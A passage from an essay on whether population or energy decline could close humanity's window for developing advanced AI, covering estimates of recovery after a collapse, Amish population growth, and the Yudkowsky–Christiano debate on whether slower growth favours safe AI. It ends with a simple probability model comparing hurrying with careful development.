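Extending fertility would be more useful, because it could change the rate of decline. Many people have fewer children than they want because they start late, and some would have another if they could do so at 50. With 30-year generations, a rise from 1.48 to 1.77 children per woman would lengthen the time the population takes to halve from 60 years to 120. Having children later would also slow the decline by lengthening generations. If the average mother were 45 instead of 30 and still had 1.48 children, the population would halve every 90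 years, although births would fall temporarily while women waited.

Artificial wombs would probably do less. About 25,000 children a year are born extremely early in Europe, less than 1% of all births, so saving them all would hardly affect the population. A complete artificial womb would spare women pregnancy and help those who can't carry a child. But parents would still have to pay for housing and look after the child for much longer than a pregnancy lasts.

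In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson warns that people who hope for life extension, fertility extension or artificial wombs have less than a century to find the basic concept, solve the practical details, get past regulators and make the result cheap through mass production. Incubators for premature babies could plausibly be through all four steps by the 2040s. Reprogramming has a concept but no treatment yet, and a complete artificial womb lacks even a convincing concept.

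Price may be a bigger barrier than regulation, because governments worried about low birth rates would have good reason to relax their rules. At $100,000 each, treating the roughly 130 million babies born each year, or their mothers, would cost $13 trillion, about a tenth of world output. At $1,000 each, it would cost $130 billion, less than Amazon plans to invest in 2026.

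## If the chance were missed, would it return, and is that a reason to hurry?

If a decline stopped people from developing advanced AI, their descendants might still manage it centuries later. Some writers doubt that anyone would get a second chance, and conclude that society should develop technology as fast as it can. A second chance looks likely, though it could take a very long time and might go worse than the first. Whether to hurry also depends on how much danger hurrying would add.

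### The closing window

*Why safety is not safe* opens in the year 3009, with a librarian travelling by horse and cart. He wants to know what happened to an earlier civilisation that had flown to the moon. He finds no trace of a great war or plague, and dies without an answer. Long afterwards the Earth becomes less hospitable and humanity dies out.

Rwallace, who wrote the essay, argues that civilisations can stall for reasons nobody notices at the time or fully understands later. In the past, when one faltered, another carried on, but in a globalised world there may soon be "no more outside". Nobody can tell when the present opportunity will end, or whether it will come again. Rwallace therefore wants progress to be as fast as possible, so that people can settle other planets and create a new outside.

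He adds that people underestimate stagnation because they evolved to watch for threats they could do something about, such as leopards and enemies. He also says that more than fifty million people die each year because technology isn't good enough to save them.

The possibility that civilisations stall for unknown reasons is a weak argument for hurrying. If we don't know the cause, we can't tell whether moving faster would protect against it. Fast growth might even be the cause, for instance by using up resources. One commenter preferred to use the present period of relative safety to prepare for several different dangers, which makes more sense when the danger is unknown.

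### What happened to China's fleets

Rwallace's main example is Ming China. Between 1405 and 1433 Admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions across the Indian Ocean, reaching East Africa with ships arguably better than any Europe could build. By the sixteenth century the fleets were gone. Rwallace says the immediate cause was political and that historians still disagree about the deeper ones.

But the people involved knew some of the reasons the fleets stopped sailing. The voyages were expensive displays of imperial power, and many officials thought them wasteful. The emperor who had ordered them died in 1424. The government also had to defend its northern border against the Mongols, who captured a later emperor in 1449. Historians disagree about how much each of these mattered.

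China's industrial capacity did not collapse either. Its population roughly doubled over the next two centuries, and private merchants kept trading across South-East Asia, often illegally. The Ming government abandoned one technology while the country grew, so this isn't an example of slow decline. Fusion and brain emulation still face a real risk of being abandoned in the same way, because they depend on a few funders.

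The example better supports the claim about an outside. After the king of Portugal turned down his plan, Columbus could take it to Spain, but a Chinese admiral had only one emperor to ask. By that standard AI still has an outside, because the United States and China develop it separately and neither can order the other to stop. Population has much less of one, since birth rates are falling almost everywhere. The same is true of the most advanced chips, because every company that makes them needs ASML's machines.

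### What later generations would inherit

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how long a collapse lasts from whether recovery is possible. A society could spend centuries with little industry and still recover, and it wouldn't have to rebuild today's institutions or machines to do so. The loss would be permanent only if something stopped every later attempt to recover.

Some commenters on *Why safety is not safe* thought that a lack of resources might prevent the chance from returning. One said that people had already used nearly all the ores that a society with 1200s technology could reach. Another asked why anyone would need to mine when the ruins of an industrial civilisation would be better ore than any natural deposit. The reply was that use scatters metals. A geologist can predict where copper lies in the ground, but not where people dropped a billion small pieces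 of it.

A society rebuilding its industry could probably get enough iron from scrap. The world has more than 20 billion tonnes of steel in use, much of it in bridges, ships and large buildings. If only 1% remained usable, it would equal more than eighty years of British iron production at the 1850 rate. Rare metals in electronics would be harder to recover, because each device contains so little of them.

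Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, is more pessimistic and thinks much of the refined metal could corrode into thinly spread particles within about 500 years. But the book he cites for that figure, Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us*, describes aluminium parts and stainless steel pans that are still solid after 500 years. Ordinary steel does rust, but rust is iron oxide, like most iron ore. Much of it would stay where the steel had been.

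Arepo also calculates that if each round of recycling lost 5% of the metal and people recycled everything once a decade, half would be gone in about 130 years. If they recycled it every forty years, losing half would take more than five centuries. Either way, they would have time to learn to use poorer ores.

Fuel is a bigger problem. In *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a guide to rebuilding civilisation, considers whether a society could industrialise without coal, oil or gas. His answer, quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, is "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". The society could connect generators to windmills and waterwheels, later build dams, and run electric trains and trams, but it would still need intense heat to make metal, glass, cement and fertiliser. He thinks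 the best option is probably to burn wood for heat and use renewable electricity for the rest, which would work only for a fairly small population.

Population matters because charcoal could restart an iron industry, but not one of the present size. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that making a tonne of iron takes charcoal from three tonnes of dry wood, and that a hectare of woodland grows four tonnes of wood a year. Britain's iron output of 1850 would then need about 17,000 square kilometres of woodland, or 8% of the island. Today's world output would need about a quarter of the world's forests.

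Electricity would not stop a recovering society from developing AI, but making the chips might. A traditional windmill fitted with a generator has produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year, slightly more than the total energy an average European uses. Repeating Meta's Llama training run on old chips would take perhaps 80 megawatts, which about 14,000 such windmills or one good-sized dam could supply.

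How much fuel remained would depend on what caused the decline. If the cause was energy depletion, the easily reached oil and coal would be gone by definition. If the cause was low fertility, the shrinking population would have left a lot of coal in the ground.

The speed of the decline matters too. After a sudden plague, the survivors would inherit almost everything. During three centuries of slow decline, each generation would melt down scrap, burn the remaining fuel and wear out the tools, leaving less for the next. But people would have much more time to pass on their skills.

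### Books and lost skills

In 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez studied recovery from civilisational collapse. She considers surviving knowledge one of the main advantages a second industrial revolution would have over the first. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Paper could last for centuries in those regions.

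Old objects would also help. Toolmakers took two or three hundred years to learn to cut the first precise metal screws, but anyone who found one could use it to make more. In the 1980s an American machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

Rodriguez also gives examples of societies that lost skills despite having something to copy. People on the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, which left them stranded for generations. Europeans mostly forgot how to make concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Neither society had a printed manual, which is a good reason to expect a later society with manuals to do better. But the engineers who tried to remake Fogbank did have records, and the records left out the impurity that mattered. Books would probably be good enough for recovering crop rotation,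 vaccines and generators, but much less reliable for advanced chips.

Later readers would also have to understand the books. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a model of how civilisations collapse and recover, says that people might need a long time to decipher stores of knowledge left for them, if they found them at all. A slow decline makes such a delay less likely, since people would keep speaking and teaching the languages the books were written in.

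### How long would recovery take?

Rodriguez considered a case much worse than slow decline, in which a catastrophe sends the survivors back to hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return quickly, because people had invented it independently in several parts of the world once the climate stabilised after the last ice age.

An industrial revolution is harder to predict because it has happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, came close to industrialising. Others think Britain needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's main estimate is that farming societies would usually need about 10,000 years to industrialise, with a 90% range from 500 to 30,000 years. If Britain was very lucky, the average wait would be 90,000 years.

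She then estimated how a second attempt would differ from the first:

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover materials and machines | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving books and knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth, from hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
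| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| Combined | 3 to 90 times |

Dividing Rodriguez's two waiting times by the combined effect gives 100 to 3,700 years in the better case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the worse one. The largest effect, from the survival of institutions and values, is also the least certain. Rodriguez calls her view that they would survive "very speculative", and without this effect the better case becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

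A reader of her analysis thought 200 years would be enough, with one century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to copy the machines left behind. The reader argued that most of the time in the past had gone into inventing things, and that the survivors would already know what was possible. That is a good reason to doubt the longest estimates. But the 200-year estimate holds only if a poor society would spend its small surplus on rebuilding aeroplanes instead of on soldiers and monuments.

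Rodriguez estimated the chance of eventual recovery at between 97% and 99.99% by comparing the waiting time with the risk of natural extinction, which is probably below one in 870,000 a year. But her calculation assumes that every century brings some chance of an industrial revolution, so a long enough wait almost guarantees one. It leaves out the possibility of a permanent obstacle. When she published the work as a rough draft more than two years later, she had come to think lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming difficult for a very long time.

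The philosopher William MacAskill is less confident of recovery. Arepo quotes him as putting the chance of recovering from such a catastrophe at 95% or more with today's resources, and below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels. Both figures are personal judgements, but even the lower one makes recovery much more likely than not.

All these estimates stop well short of AI. A society that had regained steam engines or even the technology of 1945 would still have to develop computers and then find enough customers to support advanced chip factories. That took most of a century the first time, in a rapidly growing world.

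### Would high-fertility groups restart growth?

In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, Robin Hanson expects the Amish and similar groups to end the population decline. He compares them to the early Christians, who in his view outbred the rest of the Roman Empire. If no such group succeeds, he thinks humanity will die out.

Suppose the world's population peaks at nine billion in 2056 and then halves every 60 years, while the Amish keep doubling every 20. The total would reach its lowest point around 2225, at about 1.7 billion, close to the world's population in 1900. If the Amish doubled only every 30 years, the low point would come around 2305, at about 760 million, as in the middle of the eighteenth century. Growth in other high-fertility groups would bring an earlier recovery. So if low fertility were the only problem, the population would never fall close to the few scattered survivors that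 Rodriguez considered.

The Amish may not keep growing like this. A commenter on Hanson's post argues that hundreds of millions of people couldn't all live in small farming communities, so they would have to move to cities, where they would meet the culture that lowers birth rates. Members can also leave. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* describes substantial losses of this kind, but the Amish still grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013. Leaving would become less attractive if the outside world were getting poorer.

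Even if these groups restored the population, they might not want AI. The Amish restrict cars, phones, the internet and outside schools because these bring members into contact with strangers. Hanson thinks such groups could discard much of today's knowledge, as medieval monks probably discarded Roman manuscripts that offended them. He considers scattering data chips that hold knowledge, along with entertainment to attract people, but expects the new leaders to find and destroy them. He says it would be better to separate useful knowledge from the modern values these groups reject.

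Such a refusal would probably not last for ever, though it could still delay AI by many centuries. The groups avoid technology largely to protect themselves from the surrounding culture, and that culture would be gone if they took over the world. They would also split into rival communities, and one that allowed better tools would grow richer and stronger than its neighbours.

### Each new attempt might be harder

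Arepo thinks that people who study collapse focus too much on whether civilisation would recover and too little on what would happen afterwards. A recovered society would again have nuclear weapons or engineered diseases before it had colonies that could survive a disaster on Earth. With poorer resources, it would develop more slowly and spend longer in the dangerous period between the two.

His formula for the chance that the *k*th civilisation gets through without another collapse amounts to

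chance of success = (1 − *r*)^(*N* × *f*^(*k* − 1))

Here *r* is the yearly chance of collapse and *N* is the length of the dangerous period in years. The factor *f*, which he calls friction, is how many times longer each civilisation takes than the one before. The table uses his shortest period, 120 years, of which the present civilisation has survived 80.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Now, with 40 years left | Second attempt, no friction | Friction of 1.4 | Friction of 4 |
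|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 89% | 84% | 62% |
| 0.3% | 89% | 70% | 60% | 24% |
| 1.6% | 52% | 14% | 6% | Almost none |

Arepo doesn't consider the case without friction, but that case shows that starting again would lower the chance of success even with unlimited resources. In the middle row, the chance falls from 89% to 70% only because the new civilisation has to survive all 120 years. Friction of 1.4 lowers it by only another ten points.

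Arepo admits he is guessing at the amount of friction and thinks it could be 16 or more. The model also keeps the yearly danger the same however slowly a civilisation develops. A society with little energy might build fewer weapons, and people who knew how the last civilisation had ended might be more careful.

He concludes that faster progress is generally good, perhaps even if it adds some risk, because it shortens the dangerous period and uses fewer resources. But he grants that his argument is irrelevant if AI arrives within about a decade and will either kill everyone or solve humanity's other problems. Some of the forecasts discussed earlier put AI that soon. Anyone who accepts those forecasts and thinks AI could be that dangerous should worry more about how safe it will be than about how much copper would be left for the next civilisation.

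### Yudkowsky's case for slower growth

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades, asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether economic stagnation might be good news. "FAI" stands for Friendly AI, whose goals stay good for people even as it improves itself. He thought the future depended on whether someone built a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one.

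He expected Friendly AI to need a long series of insights, each building on the last, so extra researchers would not speed it up much. Many people working separately could more easily build unfriendly AI in pieces, and it would gain more from extra computing power. Because economic growth supplies both researchers and computing power, it would help unfriendly AI more, and slower growth would leave more time to work on safety.

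Suppose the safety work takes 30 years however many people do it, while unfriendly AI needs 40 years of work at today's rate. If the resources for AI grow by 4% a year, unfriendly AI arrives after 24 years, before the safety work is finished. If they grow by 1%, it arrives after 34 years, and if they shrink by 1%, after 51. The numbers are invented, but they show how even a mild slowdown could change which comes first.

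Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that this required a long list of assumptions to all be true, which he gave less than a 1% chance. He also argued that growth speeds up almost everything people are deliberately trying to do, including science, education and better government. It speeds up wars, accidents and resource depletion less, and doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters at all, so a faster-growing world makes more progress for each disaster it suffers.

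Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. He thought several of Christiano's steps were either unnecessary or very likely. Multiplying the odds he gave for the steps he considered relevant produces a chance of about 50 to 66%. Their estimates for the same argument therefore differed by a factor of more than fifty, and neither man had data that could settle the disagreement.

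Since 2013, AI has come to depend on enormous amounts of compute, as Yudkowsky expected of unfriendly AI. But much safety research now consists of experiments on the latest models. These experiments also need compute, and researchers can't run them until the models exist, so slower growth would hold back some safety work too. His argument is still convincing for theoretical work that a few people can do with pen and paper.

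Others have argued that growth makes societies safer, because richer societies can afford to spend more on safety. A reader discussing one such model in *Existential risk and economic growth* noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. The benefits came later, so they would help little if the most dangerous AI is only decades away.

### Is a poorer society a safer one?

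*The great energy descent (short version)* goes further than the case for slowing down, arguing that an actual decline might make people safer. The post cites the energy writer Richard Heinberg, who thinks people now have so much power that they could wipe themselves out by accident. It accepts that a society with less energy might be unable to stop an asteroid and that humanity would give up any hope of settling the galaxy, but describes that hope as unrealistic anyway.

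A decline would plausibly reduce dangers that depend on continued industrial growth, such as much more powerful AI, but it would do less about dangers that already exist. A declining society would inherit thousands of nuclear warheads and millions of AI chips, and an engineered disease needs only a laboratory and a few skilled people. North Korea built nuclear weapons while it was very poor.

A poorer society might also handle these dangers worse. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wanted AI to arrive in a society with plenty of trust and little scarcity, and feared that slow growth would make people "bitter and cutthroat". Another expected that voters in a slowdown would take more technological risks to restore growth, and that people urging caution would have less money. A third pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China could slow the economy while speeding up research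 with military uses.

The Great Depression gives these worries some support. It helped bring Hitler to power, and the war that followed led governments to develop nuclear weapons in a hurry. But the Depression was sudden and left millions unemployed within a few years. Japan's economy has grown very slowly since the 1990s, and the country is still peaceful and democratic. A slow decline might be no more dangerous than Japan's stagnation, at least while people still had enough to live on.

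Decline would also create pressure to rush. If a shrinking society came to see AI as its only way to replace missing workers and researchers, people would be less likely to heed warnings about safety. The extra time that Yudkowsky hoped for might pass without anyone using it to make AI safer.

### When is hurrying worth the risk?

The disagreement comes down to a few probabilities. Let *w* be the chance that decline or disaster closes the window before AI is ready, and *g* the chance that AI turns out well if people do build it. If the window closes, let *v* be the chance that a later civilisation reaches an equally good outcome. Then

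chance of a good outcome = (1 − *w*) × *g* + *w* × *v*

Suppose, for illustration, that hurrying produces AI in 10 years with a 70% chance of going well, while being careful takes 30 years and raises that chance to 80%.

| Yearly chance that the window closes | Hurry, no second chance | Careful, no second chance | Hurry, *v* = 50% | Careful, *v* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69% | 78% | 70% | 79% |
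| 1% | 63% | 59% | 68% | 72% |
| 3% | 52% | 32% | 65% | 62% |

If the risk of the window closing is 1% a year, the better choice depends on whether a missed chance can return. If it can't, hurrying is better once the risk exceeds about 0.7% a year, or one in eight over the extra twenty years. If a later civilisation would have an even chance of success, the risk has to exceed 2% a year, or one in three over the twenty years.

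How much the extra time would improve safety matters just as much. If twenty more years raised the chance of a good outcome only from 70% to 72%, and there was no second chance, hurrying would be better at any yearly risk of collapse above 0.14%. Someone who thinks extra time would hardly improve safety can therefore favour speed even if collapse is unlikely.

Slow decline alone probably can't end the chance soon enough to justify hurrying in the first of these cases. Population is unlikely to peak before the 2050s, and the energy forecasts have repeatedly been too early. Nuclear war could end the chance much sooner. Arepo cites estimates of the risk between 0.02% and 0.38% a year, and calculates a much higher figure by counting Cold War near misses. But hurrying might increase that risk, because a race to build AI could make war more likely.

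The calculation leaves out the fifty million people who die each year. If AI could prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, about a billion people would die during a twenty-year delay. If a bad outcome meant that AI killed everyone, raising the chance of a good outcome by ten percentage points would save, on average, about 800 million people alive today. On these generous assumptions, someone who counted only people alive today could reasonably prefer to hurry, but caring about future generations as well would give them more reason to wait.

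Rwallace asked for faster progress in general, but people can speed up some technologies and not others. Building solar power and fission plants sooner would make an energy shortage less likely without making AI more dangerous. Researchers can also move quickly while keeping a discovery from spreading. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists instead chose heavy water, which was scarce, though historians disagree about how much this choice slowed them.

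Another option is to improve the odds of a second chance. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* says people can influence how far and how quickly a civilisation recovers, for example with "recovery kits" of essential knowledge. After the first atomic bombs, the president of Harvard asked his chief librarian to plan something similar. The librarian worked out how to microfilm the 500,000 most important volumes and bury about ten copies around the country. They dropped the plan, partly for fear of causing panic. A similar store already exists for crops. Norway built the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Arctic for about $9 million, and it holds more than a million seed samples.
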